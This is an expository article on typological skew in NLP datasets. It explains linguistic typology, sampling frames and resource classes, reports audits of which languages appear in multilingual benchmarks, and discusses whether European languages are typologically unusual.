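# Typological Skew in NLP Datasets: How to Measure It, What It Does to Evaluation, and How to Choose Languages Better

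## How languages differ and what a language sample is

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that builds systems for handling human language, such as translation programs, speech recognisers and chatbots. People speak roughly 7,000 languages, but researchers test these systems on a small share of them, which nobody chose to be representative. Typological skew is a mismatch between the grammatical properties of such a set of languages and those of the world's languages as a whole. A developer who tests on a skewed set can miss some failures or report an average score that would not hold for a more representative set.

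The figure of 7,000 languages is approximate, because the line between a language and a dialect is partly social and political. *Modeling Language Variation and Universals* (Ponti, O'Horan and colleagues, 2018) cites 7,748 languages from one catalogue, Glottolog, and 7,097 from another, Ethnologue.

### Features and their values

Linguistic typology is the systematic comparison of languages to study how they vary. A typological feature is a structural property that linguists can compare across languages, such as the order of verb and object. A feature value is one of the feature's options, such as "verb before object". The table below gives values for four languages from the World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS), a database of 192 features. The Conlang Atlas of Language Structures, a website for people who invent languages, reproduces these values in *Features for English*, *Features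 for Japanese*, *Features for Swahili* and *Features for Greenlandic (West)*. Kalaallisut is the Greenlanders' own name for West Greenlandic.

| Feature | English | Japanese | Swahili | Kalaallisut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic word order | subject, verb, object | subject, object, verb | subject, verb, object | subject, object, verb |
| Prefixes or suffixes | predominantly suffixing | predominantly suffixing | moderate preference for prefixing | predominantly suffixing |
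| Reduplication | none | full only | full and partial | none |
| Evidentials | none | indirect only | none | indirect only |
| Separate inclusive and exclusive "we" | no | no | no | no |

Word order tends to go with other grammatical features. Joseph Greenberg noticed in 1963 that languages that put the verb before the object usually have prepositions ("in the house"). *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages* (Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues, 2026) uses this finding as its example of a general pattern. All four languages here fit. English and Swahili have prepositions, while Japanese and Kalaallisut, which put the verb last, have postpositions ("the house in"). So a test set without verb-final languages will probably have few postpositions too.

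The second row is about affixes, the meaningful pieces that attach to a word. A prefix attaches at the front, and a suffix attaches at the end, like the *-ed* in English *painted*. Siewierska's *Datapoint Swahili* gives the example *ni-li-mw-ona*, "I saw him", which has three prefixes before the verb "see": *ni-* for "I", *li-* for the past and *mw-* for "him".

A value such as "predominantly suffixing" depends on how a linguist chose to define it. In *Prefixing vs. Suffixing in Inflectional Morphology*, Dryer scored languages on ten kinds of grammatical affix, including plural markers on nouns and tense markers on verbs. A language got a suffixing point for each kind it expresses mostly with suffixes and a prefixing point for each kind it expresses mostly with prefixes. Three kinds that Dryer considered especially important counted double. A language with more than 80% suffixing points is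 predominantly suffixing, and one with between 60% and 80% has a moderate preference for suffixing. Beja, a language of Sudan, has 10 suffixing points and 3 prefixing points, so at 77% it just misses the top class. Of 969 languages, 406 are predominantly suffixing and 58 predominantly prefixing. The cut-offs are conventions, and any calculation that treats two neighbouring values as simply "different" depends on them.

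Polysynthetic languages use affixes much more extensively. *The Oxford Handbook of Polysynthesis* (Fortescue, Mithun and Evans, 2017) describes them as languages in which a single verb form can express what would be a whole sentence in English. In Kalaallisut, for example, *illoqarpoq* means "she has a house" and consists of *illo-* "house", *-qar-* "have" and *-poq*, an ending for a statement about a third person. Linguists have no agreed definition of the class, and the table has no row for it because no WALS feature captures it well. The closest feature, from Bickel and Nichols's *Inflectional Synthesis of the Verb*, counts how many categories, such as tense or agreement, a verb form can carry. It puts Kalaallisut in the same class as Japanese and Swahili, with four to five categories per word. The count leaves out pieces like *-qar-*, which build new words.

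Reduplication is the repetition of a word or part of one to change its meaning or grammar. Rubino's *Reduplication* gives an example of full reduplication from Tagalog, where *mag-isip* is "to think" and *mag-isip-isip* is "to think about seriously". Partial reduplication repeats only a piece, as in Pangasinan, another language of the Philippines, where *manók* is "chicken" and *manómanók* is "chickens". Of the 368 languages on Rubino's map, 278 use both kinds productively and 55, including English and Kalaallisut, use neither.

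An evidential is a grammatical marker of how the speaker knows something. In Turkish, *Ahmet geldi* and *Ahmet gelmiş* both mean "Ahmet came", but a speaker uses the first after seeing it happen and the second after hearing about it or working it out. In *Semantic Distinctions of Evidentiality*, de Haan does not count optional adverbs such as English "reportedly" as evidentials. By de Haan's count, 181 of 418 languages have no evidentials, 166 mark only indirect evidence, and 71 mark both direct and indirect evidence, as Turkish does.

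All four languages agree only in the last row. Many languages have two words for "we", an inclusive one that includes the listener and an exclusive one that leaves the listener out. Mandarin speakers can say *zámen* for "you and I" and *wǒmen* for "I and some others, but not you". In *Inclusive/Exclusive Distinction in Independent Pronouns*, Cysouw found this distinction in 68 of 200 languages, none of them in Europe. A system translating from English into such a language has to choose between the two words, often without any clue in the English sentence.

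### Families, genera and neighbours

Languages that descend from a common ancestor form a family. *Sampling for variety* (Miestamo, Bakker and Arppe, 2016) describes the classification Dryer made for WALS, in which a family is the highest grouping that specialists widely accept. A genus is a smaller group of more closely related languages whose common ancestor was spoken no more than 3,500 to 4,000 years ago. Germanic, Romance and Slavic are genera within the Indo-European family. The classification has 215 families and 521 genera, and a language with no known relatives, such as Basque, is a family by itself.

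Typologists like to work with genera because specialists disagree less about them than about families. For example, WALS Online's *Language Turkish* lists Turkish under the Altaic family and the Turkic genus. Grambank, a 2023 database that covers 195 grammatical features in 2,467 language varieties, lists Turkic itself as the family in Hübler's *Language Turkish*. Both databases group the Turkic languages together, but only WALS places them in a larger family.

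Related languages share much of their grammar through inheritance. Africa has more predominantly prefixing languages than any other part of Dryer's map, and most of them are Bantu languages, which largely inherited their prefixing from a common ancestor. Low scores on thirty prefixing Bantu languages are therefore close to a single observation about the effect of prefixing, and that effect is confounded with everything else Bantu languages have in common.

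Neighbouring languages also borrow features from each other. Albanian, Romanian and Bulgarian belong to three different genera, but all three put the definite article after the noun, which Ponti and colleagues attribute to their closeness in the Balkans. Kannada, in southern India, lost its inclusive "we" under the influence of neighbouring Indo-Aryan languages. Cysouw also mapped the distinction between inclusive and exclusive "we" across 71 languages of the Pama-Nyungan group, which covers most of Australia, and found that it follows geography more closely than descent.

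Contact and slow change also make family membership an unreliable guide to how similar two languages are. Ploeger and colleagues found that for 32% of the languages in Grambank, the language whose feature values overlap most with its own belongs to a different family. In most of the 25 largest families, two members share fewer than 60% of their feature values on average. A set of languages from five families may therefore be very mixed or rather uniform.

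### Benchmarks and the claim of language independence

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with agreed answers and a scoring rule, used to compare systems. A multilingual model is one model trained on text in many languages. A tokeniser is a program that cuts text into short pieces, often parts of words, that a model takes as input and produces as output. Zero-shot testing means scoring a model on a language for which it had no training examples labelled with the right answer.

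Developers often call a system language-agnostic if nobody wrote rules of any particular language into it, and they infer that in principle it works for any language with enough text. The linguist Emily Bender disputed this inference in two papers, published in 2009 and 2011, arguing that a system's design can suit some languages better than others without anyone intending it. For example, a model that predicts each word from the two or three before it contains no grammar rules. It still works best for languages like English, where words have few forms and a fairly fixed order, because the same sequences recur often enough to learn from. In a language where a verb has hundreds of forms, most sequences in a new text will never have appeared in the training data.

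That example is dated, since neural models handle unseen sequences far better, but the argument does not depend on it. Ponti and colleagues apply the argument to designing architectures and tuning training settings, which researchers mostly do on a handful of languages. They also report that Richard Sproat disagreed, arguing in 2016 that a system that learns from data should not need to commit to hand-made language types. His objection concerns whether to build typological features into a model. It is not a reason to skip the test, because the strength of a claim of language independence depends on the range of languages tested.

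### Universe, frame and sample

Typologists have long had to generalise from a few languages to all languages, and their terms for doing so go back to a 1978 paper by Alan Bell. The universe is everything under study, the sampling frame is the list one can draw from in practice, and the sample is what one actually observes. A typologist's universe can be enormous. Miestamo and colleagues cite a rough estimate that 233,000 languages have arisen and died out over 40,000 years, and all of them would be evidence of what a human language can be if they had been recorded. In NLP, the universe is usually the living languages that developers claim a system works for.

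Ploeger and colleagues divide the frame into a catalogue frame, the languages with typological descriptions, and a corpus frame, the languages with usable datasets. Suppose a team wants to say that its question-answering system works for the world's languages. Its universe is about 7,000 languages, and its catalogue frame could be the 2,500 or so whose grammar is described in Grambank. If suitable test questions exist in 60 languages, those 60 are its corpus frame, and the 15 on which it runs the system are its sample. The sample cannot include a feature value that none of the 60 has, however carefully the team chooses the 15.

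There are several ways to get from frame to sample, and they suit different purposes.

- **Random sample.** Every language has the same chance and no other criterion applies. Twenty languages drawn this way from 7,000 would include about three from the Niger-Congo family, which has more than 1,000 members, while Basque would have a chance of 1 in 350. Random samples can show how common something is, but they have to be large.
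- **Probability sample.** The languages are as independent of one another as possible, in descent and in geography, which is what a statistical test needs, for instance a test of whether word order affects scores. Independence limits the size. With more than 215 languages, on Dryer's classification, some must share a family, and contact between neighbours lowers the practical limit further. Revere Perkins recommended around a hundred for most purposes.
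- **Variety sample.** The aim is to include as many different feature values as possible, rare ones too, because an unusual language is where a general claim is most likely to break. Shared ancestry does less harm here and more languages are nearly always better. But rare types get far more room than they have in the world, so the average score over a variety sample does not estimate the score on a typical language.
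- **Convenience sample.** It consists of the languages for which data already exist.

Ploeger and colleagues found that multilingual NLP researchers commonly choose their languages first and only afterwards describe them as diverse, usually by counting language families. Even if the description is accurate, the sample is in most cases still a convenience sample, so it leaves out languages with little available data.

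### The six resource classes

*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) shows most clearly how uneven the data are. It sorts languages into six groups by how much unlabelled text and how many labelled datasets each has. It measures unlabelled text by the number of Wikipedia pages, and counts labelled datasets in the catalogues of LDC and ELRA, two organisations that distribute language data.

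| Class | Joshi and colleagues' name | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | 222 | 1.0 billion | Greenlandic, Navajo |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Irish |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Hebrew |
| 4 | The Underdogs | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean |
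| 5 | The Winners | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Japanese |

Class 3 has plenty of text but few labelled datasets, and class 4 has a great deal of text and a fair number of datasets. Classes 3 to 5 hold 53 languages, about 2% of the 2,485 that the classification covers. It leaves out more than 4,000 of the world's languages. The placements date from 2020, so a language may have moved since, and they ignore data outside the two catalogues. The classes are still a useful shorthand. Among the languages in the first table, English and Japanese are in class 5, Swahili is in class 2 and Kalaallisut is in class 1.

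### Two meanings of skew

Writers use "skew" for two faults. One is missing values, meaning that some option found in the world's languages does not occur in the set. The four languages in the first table have no inclusive "we" and no direct evidentials, so a system could mishandle both in every language that has them without changing its scores on these four. Joshi and colleagues counted 1,139 feature values in WALS and found that 549 of them (48%) occur in languages of classes 0 to 2 but in no language of classes 3 to 5. That count should be treated with some caution, because 23 of the missing values come from a single feature, on double negation in languages with English-like word order, which WALS describes for only 38 languages.

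The other fault is wrong proportions, where some values are too common and others too rare, even if every value is present. Two of the four languages lack reduplication, against 15% of the languages on Rubino's map, and three are predominantly suffixing, against 42% on Dryer's. These comparisons are approximate, because WALS does not represent the world's languages perfectly either. Failures still show up in the scores for individual languages, but the average gives too much weight to the overrepresented types.

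The two faults need different fixes, and fixing one can make the other worse. Adding Turkish to the four languages would bring in direct evidentials. But Turkish is predominantly suffixing, as Dryer records in *Datapoint Turkish*, so the share of such languages in the set would rise from 75% to 80%, even further from 42%.

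## Which languages get studied, and why

Both faults start with the choice of languages. Three surveys have counted which languages are used: one in papers that call their languages typologically diverse, one in benchmark papers from 2021 to 2024, and one in 51 multilingual benchmarks available in 2026. The top-ranked languages differ between the surveys, but in each one a small group recurs.

### Languages in research papers

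Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues (2024), in *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?*, studied researchers who at least meant to avoid skew. They searched the titles and abstracts of about 153,000 papers published up to 2023 for phrases such as "typologically diverse languages" and found 194 papers. Two of the team read these and kept the 110 that made the claim about their own set of languages, excluding papers that only used a dataset someone else had called diverse.

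The median paper used 11 languages, and the middle half used between 8 and 18. The smallest set had 2 languages and the largest 90, and four papers did not name their languages. The papers used 315 languages in total, but 160 of them appear in only one paper each. English is in 63 papers, German in 60, Russian in 58 and Finnish in 57. No language of the Americas is in more than 10 papers. Papers that don't claim to use diverse languages probably cover an even narrower range.

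A large share of the 110 papers gave no reason for calling their languages diverse. Some counted language families. One team wanted its 24 languages to cover "a reasonable variety of language families", and MIRACL, a benchmark for search engines, reported 10 families and 13 sub-families among its 18 languages. Others listed grammatical properties or cited WALS. Jancso and colleagues (2020) were unusual in using typology to choose their languages. They used an algorithm to group languages with similar features in two typological databases, then sampled from the groups that were furthest apart.

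The label has no agreed standard, so papers apply it to very different sets of languages. One of the 110 papers applied it to English, French and Spanish. Thirty-eight of the papers introduced a dataset, so everyone who later uses that data inherits the label.

Benchmark papers in general show a similar skew. In *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 that present labelled datasets in languages other than English. Although they excluded English-only benchmarks, English still appeared most often, with nearly 1,000 occurrences, presumably because many multilingual datasets include it for comparison. Chinese, Spanish, French and German were also near the top.

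### Languages in the benchmarks of 2026

The most recent count comes from Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*. They gathered 51 public benchmarks from literature searches, leaderboards and community repositories, 22 of which combine or mix existing datasets. They counted a dataset once even if it appeared in several benchmarks. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 read the paper behind each benchmark and extracted its datasets, their languages and how the data were made, with a supporting passage for each judgement. The researchers checked the results by hand. They took language families, regions and scripts from Glottolog, and resource classes from Joshi and colleagues.

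The result is 242 datasets in 219 languages, about 3% of the world's languages. Indo-European accounts for 83 of the 219 (38%), although it has fewer than a tenth of the world's languages. Atlantic-Congo, the large African family that includes the Bantu languages, comes next with 39, almost all of which are there because of a few benchmarks for African languages. Afro-Asiatic has 20 and Austronesian 18. The languages belong to 29 families, 16 of which contribute only 17 languages between them.

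The regional figures show how much the depth of coverage varies. The last column of the table gives the number of dataset-language pairs divided by the number of languages. Uppadhyay and colleagues charted these pairs in an April draft of the same paper.

| Region | Languages | Dataset–language pairings | Datasets per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 62 | 543 | 8.8 |
| Europe | 45 | 695 | 15.4 |
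| South Asia | 43 | 636 | 14.8 |
| Americas | 14 | 23 | 1.6 |
| Central Asia | 9 | 60 | 6.7 |
| Oceania | 2 | 4 | 2.0 |

A European language appears in about 15 datasets on average, more than nine times as many as a language of the Americas. The audit includes two of Oceania's more than 1,400 living languages.

The figure for South Asia may be too high relative to other regions. At least 15 of the 51 benchmarks are devoted to Indian languages, and the authors work at Microsoft Research India, so they may have found a larger share of the benchmarks that exist there. This probably also explains why Hindi is among the most frequent languages in the audit, along with Chinese, Spanish, Swahili and Arabic, while German and Russian are the most frequent in the 110 papers.

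The languages are spread as unevenly across scripts as across families. Of the 219 languages, 118 (54%) use the Latin alphabet. The 65% in the April draft's chart is their share of the 182 languages written in the fifteen scripts shown. Arabic script is next with 16 languages, then Devanagari with 14 and Cyrillic with 13. The Ethiopic, Khmer and Burmese scripts each appear in only one to three benchmarks.

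One figure in the October version of the audit is wrong. It gives the number of languages found in only one dataset as "48 of 219 languages (37%)", but 48 is 22% of 219. The error mixes up two figures from the April draft, in which 48 languages (22%) appear in only one *dataset* and 82 languages (37%) appear in only one *benchmark*. The numbers differ because a benchmark can hold several datasets, so at least 34 languages have two or more datasets, all inside a single benchmark. A developer who gets a surprising score in one of the 82 languages has no other benchmark to check it against.

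Counting languages by resource class can make coverage look better than it is. About 65% of the languages in the audit are in classes 0 and 1, which have the least data, but a language in classes 0 to 2 typically has tests for only one to three kinds of task.

### How a language gets into a dataset

A language usually needs written text before it can be included in a dataset. Wu and colleagues found that 17% of the benchmarks they collected draw on news, 13.3% on social media and 9.6% on Wikipedia. A language with no online newspapers, little social media and no Wikipedia is hard to include from these sources. According to *The State of Multilingual AI*, developers also typically give priority to the languages with the most online text when they choose training data. Benchmark builders then have less reason to test other languages, since models will do badly on them anyway.

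Some tests need expert annotation as well as text. A treebank, for example, is a collection of sentences in which annotators have marked the grammatical relations between the words. Universal Dependencies, which began in 2014, publishes treebanks for many languages in one common format. *Universal Dependencies v2* (Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2020) describes the project as an open community effort with more than 300 contributors. So a language is included when somebody contributes a treebank for it, and there are no quotas for language families or types of grammar.

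In the early years, contributors typically started from existing treebanks. *Left-corner Methods for Syntactic Modeling with Universal Structural Constraints* (2016) describes the usual procedure, in which a script converted an older treebank to the common format and people corrected the errors by hand. The Finnish data, for example, came from the Turku Dependency Treebank, the Persian data from a treebank made at Uppsala, and the German, Spanish and Indonesian data from a collection by Google. If a language had no older treebank, trained annotators had to start from nothing.

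This history shows clearly in Universal Dependencies. By 2020 it had 90 languages, and 48 of them (53%) were Indo-European. The share had been 60% in an earlier release, so the project was slowly broadening. The same history may also help explain why Finnish, with only about five million speakers, is so prominent in the 110 papers. Finnish already had two treebanks in an early release of Universal Dependencies. It is also an easy way to add variety to a mostly European set, because it is not Indo-European and its words have many endings.

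#### Speakers and annotators

A language with many speakers is more likely to be studied, because annotators are easier to find and the results are more useful, but it can still be left out. *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for 12 Southeast Asian languages, lists the languages covered by global benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. None of those benchmarks includes Sundanese, Ilocano or Cebuano, which together have 60 million speakers, roughly ten times as many as Finnish. It matters more whether a team that builds datasets can reach those speakers and pay them. Wu and colleagues found that institutions in China, India, Germany, the UK and the USA account for at least 40% of multilingual benchmark development.

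TyDi QA, a question-answering benchmark from 2020 whose name is short for "typologically diverse", shows how collecting data directly in each language can limit the number of languages covered. Speakers wrote questions in their own language, and annotators looked for the answers in that language's Wikipedia. This avoids the unnatural wording that translation can introduce, but every language needed a Wikipedia large enough to contain answers and speakers to write and annotate. The benchmark has 11 languages, including Finnish, Swahili and Telugu, which makes it more varied than most sets of its size. Uppadhyay and colleagues found the same trade-off across their 51 benchmarks, where the datasets with the most local content cover the fewest languages.

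#### Translation

Translating an English test is the cheapest way to add languages because the same questions can be reused for each one. Translations from English make up 35% of the datasets in the audit but 56% of the dataset–language pairings, since a translated dataset tends to cover more languages.

FLORES-200 is the broadest of the well-known examples. Meta built it to test its own translation system, and its languages are essentially those the system was meant to handle. Translators put the same English sentences into about 200 languages. Because this doesn't require finding suitable text in each language first, FLORES-200 could include many languages that have almost no other test data. The method still requires people who can translate from English into a written form of the language, so languages that are mainly oral, or that few people write, remain difficult to add.

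Translation can also let a team choose its languages deliberately. XCOPA, from 2020, is a translated version of an English test in which a system picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event. Ploeger and colleagues call it a rare exception among the datasets in their review because its makers took a variety sample and explained why. The makers wanted to test models on grammatical properties that were probably absent from the training data. They could include Quechua and Haitian Creole because they did not depend on existing labelled data in those languages. XCOPA still has only 12 languages, including English.

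#### Reuse

Benchmarks that reuse existing datasets also reuse their languages. XTREME-R, published in 2021, builds on ten datasets. Its part-of-speech test, in which a system labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, has 38 languages from Universal Dependencies. Its cause-and-effect test is XCOPA, with 11 languages, and one of its question-answering tests uses 9 of the languages in TyDi QA. The number of languages per test ranges from 7, in another question-answering test, to 48, in a test on recognising names in Wikipedia text.

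XTREME-R therefore has 50 languages, but at most 7 of them can be in all ten tests. XTREME-R reports diversity indices for its languages but doesn't explain whether the indices guided the selection. Several of the source datasets had also chosen Swahili for Africa, and it is the only language in any part of XTREME-R that leans towards prefixes.

The languages in FLORES-200 have carried over to later datasets in the same way. One reading-comprehension benchmark covers 122 language varieties and takes all its passages from FLORES-200, so including a language that FLORES-200 lacks would have required new translation. Ploeger and colleagues point out that larger language sets tend to grow by adding similar languages because using an existing dataset is easier than making a new one.

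### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Coverage is somewhat wider than the audit's 219 languages suggest, because its list of 51 benchmarks omits several recent ones. One is *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025), which covers 101 languages with more than 128,000 pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The boys walk" and "The boys walks", and a model passes if it assigns the higher probability to the correct one. Earlier sets of this kind each covered only a handful of languages.

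The scale was possible because a program made the pairs. It found subjects and verbs in the Universal Dependencies treebanks and checked how consistently they agree in each language. In Dutch, a plural subject before the verb takes a plural verb 99% of the time, so a singular verb there is an error. In Turkish, such subjects take a singular verb 84% of the time, so changing the verb would often leave a grammatical sentence. Where agreement exists, the program swapped in the wrong form, taken from the treebanks or from UniMorph, a database of word forms.

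Universal Dependencies had grown to 168 languages by the release that Jumelet and colleagues used to build MultiBLiMP. Their program generated tests for many of those languages without hiring annotators for each one, but it could not cover languages that have no treebank. The choice to test agreement also shaped the language sample, because it excluded languages such as Mandarin, whose verbs do not agree with their subjects.

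*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) widens coverage by a more expensive route. It has more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions from 86 countries, all in the native language and script. They cover 91 languages and 22 scripts, up from 44 languages in its predecessor, INCLUDE. The English versions are translated from the local questions, the reverse of the usual direction. Native content is therefore less confined to a short list of languages, although 91 is still fewer than half the languages in FLORES-200.

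Regional projects are filling other gaps. *DeepSEA* adds tests in languages that the global knowledge benchmarks did not cover, and TUMLU, from 2025, does something similar for Turkic languages. This progress depends on where regional teams exist. The 51 benchmarks in the audit include several dedicated to African languages and many to Indian ones, but none to the languages of Oceania or the indigenous languages of the Americas.

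Developers also do not always use the datasets that cover more languages. Uppadhyay and colleagues examined the reports that accompanied 23 model releases between 2024 and 2026, and 35% of them included no results on any multilingual benchmark. The most common benchmarks were INCLUDE, FLORES-200 and MGSM (translated mathematics problems in about ten languages), each of which appeared in only 4 of the 23 reports. AfroBench and IrokoBench, which have questions written for African languages, appeared in almost none.

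## How typical the studied languages are of the world's languages

European languages make up a large share of most multilingual datasets, but many linguists consider them unusual. In a feature space, where each language is a point and languages that share many feature values are close together, they would lie in a sparse region. Success on languages in a sparse region is weak evidence about languages elsewhere, because few other languages are similar to them.

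The languages of northwestern Europe are unusual by several measures, which linguists calculated in different ways. But some languages that benchmarks rarely include are even more unusual, and Hindi, which is in many benchmarks, is the most typical language in one ranking.

### Standard Average European

In 1941 the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf called English and the other European languages his readers probably knew "Standard Average European". The title of Dahl's *Standard Average European as an Exotic Language* (1990) reverses the usual view that other languages are the exotic ones. Comparative linguists tended to take that view because they knew European languages best, as Haspelmath (2001) explains in *The European linguistic area*. Until late in the 20th century, they knew too little about other languages to see how peculiar the European ones are.

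Haspelmath looked for features that most Romance, Germanic, Baltic, Slavic and Balkan languages have but most of the world's languages lack. The features also had to be missing from neighbouring languages such as Welsh and Turkish, and from Indo-European languages further east, such as Persian and Hindi. Twelve features came closest to meeting these conditions.

| Feature | Example | Evidence from the rest of the world |
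|---|---|---|
| Both a definite and an indefinite article | "the book", "a book" | 31 of about 400 languages have both |
| Relative pronoun that changes form | "the woman whom I described" | exceptional outside Europe |
| Perfect tense with "have" | "I have written" | almost only in Europe |
| The person who feels something is the subject | "I like it", not "it pleases me" | no worldwide study |
| Passive made from a participle and a verb like "be" | "it was written" | 4 of 80 languages, all Indo-European |
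| Intransitive verbs derived from transitive ones | Russian *izmenit'-sja* "change", from *izmenit'* "change something" | most languages prefer the reverse |
| Owner of a body part in the dative case | German *dem Kind die Haare waschen*, "wash the child's hair" | one known case, Ewe in West Africa |
| "Nobody" without a negated verb | "nobody came" | 5 of 40 languages |
| Comparison with a particle | "bigger than" | 13 of the 18 languages in one sample that do this are European |
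| "As big as" built with a relative word | Catalan *tan ... com* | no worldwide study |
| Subject pronoun required although the verb already marks the subject | German *ihr arbeitet*, "you work" | 2 of 272 languages |
| Different words for emphatic and reflexive "self" | German *selbst* and *sich* | no worldwide study |

Some of this evidence is limited. Three features had no worldwide study in 2001, and Haspelmath relied on impressions for them. The evidence for others comes from samples of 40 or 80 languages.

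Haspelmath then counted how many of nine of these features each European language has. French and German have all nine, Dutch has eight and English has seven. Languages outside the area have at most two. English, the language NLP researchers use most, is therefore a somewhat marginal member of the group. Haspelmath warns that the nine features are not a random selection. He chose them because they were already known to fit the pattern, so the count cannot settle whether European languages are unusual overall.

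Most of the twelve features are also younger than the Indo-European family. Haspelmath's best explanation for many of them is contact between peoples during the great migrations at the end of antiquity. French and German therefore agree on all nine features despite belonging to different genera, so including both adds less variety to a dataset than a count of genera suggests. Hindi belongs to the same family, but its ancestors were not part of that contact.

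### Reduplication, evidentials and suffixes

Haspelmath suspected that the near absence of reduplication was another European trait but had no systematic evidence. Rubino's map in WALS has since provided it: 76% of its languages use both full and partial reduplication, 10% use only full reduplication, and 15%, including English, use neither. This is the clearest of the three cases because the European pattern is rare and almost none of the best-studied languages have the usual one.

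English has no grammatical evidentials, which mark the source of information. This is the most common single value in de Haan's count, at 43% of languages, so English is not unusual in this respect. But the other 57% do have evidentials, so a test set made up of languages like English leaves out a feature that most of the world's languages have.

Some northwestern European languages use a modal verb as a kind of evidential. German speakers can say *er soll krank sein*, literally "he shall be ill", to mean that he is said to be ill. This is unusual, as most languages that have evidentials use a verb ending or a separate particle. A model that handles *soll* correctly may still fail on Turkish evidential endings.

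The European preference for suffixes is also the most common pattern worldwide. "Predominantly suffixing" is the largest of Dryer's six classes, at 42%, and adding the languages with a moderate preference for suffixes brings the total to 55%. Only 16% prefer prefixes, moderately or strongly. English and Turkish are both typical here, but a dataset may contain too many languages like them and few or none that use prefixes.

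### Averaging over many features

Three features cannot show whether a language is typical overall, and choosing more by hand would repeat the problem with Haspelmath's list. Two linguists instead used WALS to score languages on many features at once.

Comrie (2016), in *Measuring language typicality, with special reference to the Americas*, calculated a typicality index for languages. A language's index is the percentage of the world's languages that share its value for a feature, averaged over all the features. The table below applies this method to the three features just discussed, for the four languages from the first section.

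| Language | Reduplication | Evidentials | Prefixes or suffixes | Average of three | Average without reduplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 15% | 43% | 42% | 33% | 43% |
| Japanese | 10% | 40% | 42% | 30% | 41% |
| Swahili | 76% | 43% | 10% | 43% | 27% |
| Kalaallisut | 15% | 40% | 42% | 32% | 41% |

Swahili scores 10% on affixes because only 94 of Dryer's 969 languages have a moderate preference for prefixing. It is still the most typical of the four languages on average, because it has the most common kind of reduplication. If reduplication is excluded, Swahili is the least typical of the four.

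Comrie reduced this instability by including only the 115 languages for which WALS has at least 100 features. The Indo-European languages of Europe all rank well within the less typical half, though not at the very bottom. The 29 indigenous languages of the Americas rank from 13th to 115th (last), and those of interior Amazonia rank between 107th and 115th. Comrie's result supports the idea that European languages are unusual, but it also shows that a team could replace them with Amazonian languages without making its sample any more typical. The reason to include Amazonian languages is that they are unusual in ways that existing datasets do not test.

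Cysouw (2011), in *Quantitative explorations of the worldwide distribution of rare characteristics*, had earlier used WALS to measure how unusual languages are. His Rarity Index averages the rarity of a language's feature values, so a high score means that the language has many values that few others share. A Group Rarity Index averages this over the languages of a family or region. Group scores are useful because a single language may be odd by accident, but a whole region with high scores needs an explanation. Northwestern Europe was one of the most exceptional regions.

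Cysouw then looked for the features responsible. A blog post, *Why German is strange* (2011), reproduces the ten rarest. Four are close to features Haspelmath had already discussed: the perfect with "have", relative pronouns, negative words such as "nothing" without a negated verb, and yes/no questions formed by changing the word order, as in "Did he?". Forming questions by word order tops Cysouw's list. Haspelmath cites a sample of 79 languages in which only seven do this, six of them European.

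Three of the ten are about sounds, whereas Haspelmath knew of no sound pattern characteristic of the European core. They are front rounded vowels such as German *ü* and *ö*, a rule for placing stress, and having uvular consonants (made at the very back of the mouth) but no uvular stop. The other three are evidentials expressed by modal verbs, demonstratives that do not distinguish near from far, and an order of verb and object that depends on the type of clause. German has this last feature because its main clauses can put the verb before the object, while its subordinate clauses put it after. English lacks both this feature and front rounded vowels, which fits Haspelmath's finding that English is further from the centre of the group than German.

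### Rankings that disagree

A popular ranking by Tyler Schnoebelen, published on the company Idibon's website, gives a more mixed picture. According to Languages of the World's *Just How Weird Are the World's Weirdest—and least Weird—Languages?* (2013), Schnoebelen discarded WALS features that covered few languages or repeated information in another feature, leaving 21 features. Schnoebelen then scored each language by how uncommon its values for those features are, adjusting for how evenly each feature's values are spread. The ranking covers the 239 languages with enough data.

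The 25 most unusual languages in the ranking include German, Dutch, Norwegian, Czech and Spanish, but also languages from Mexico, Australia and southern Africa. English is 33rd. Hindi is the most ordinary, with only one unusual value out of 21, for how it expresses possession. Its speakers say "I have a dog" roughly as "at me there is a dog", and even that construction occurs in 48 languages in WALS, compared with 63 that use a verb like "have". Hungarian and Basque, which are spoken in Europe but are not Indo-European, are also among the ten most ordinary, and Haspelmath found very few of the European features in Basque.

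The languages that dominate datasets are not all at one end of the ranking. Mandarin, one of the most prominent benchmark languages after English, is among the 25 most unusual, while its close relative Cantonese is among the ten most ordinary. Languages that share so much grammar should not be at opposite ends of a reliable ranking, which is a good reason to distrust the exact positions.

The blog post blames the choice of features, and tests this by comparing the ten most "normal" languages on 20 WALS features, some outside Schnoebelen's set. Hindi looks less normal on this list because it has a large set of consonants and a rare system of case marking. The ten languages also differ greatly from one another. Chamorro, spoken on Guam, usually puts the verb first and has no case endings, while Basque puts the verb last and has more than ten cases. The post concludes that the choice of features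 determines which languages seem weird.

That conclusion is too strong for the regional result. Europe's Indo-European languages still fall in the less typical half on Comrie's index, which requires at least 100 features per language. The conclusion is convincing for the rank of a single language, especially on a list of only 21 features. Anyone who cites "English is the 33rd weirdest language" as a fact about English should also say which features the ranking used.

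Linguists may also notice more oddities in the languages they know best. In *Evidence for High Frequency of Linguistic Rara in European Languages*, Semenuks took an online collection of rare features from the University of Konstanz and kept only those that linguists had reported in a single language. European languages had more of these features than expected by chance, based on 10,000 simulations. Semenuks attributes this to researchers being more likely to spot a rare feature in a familiar language, rather than to European languages being more unusual.

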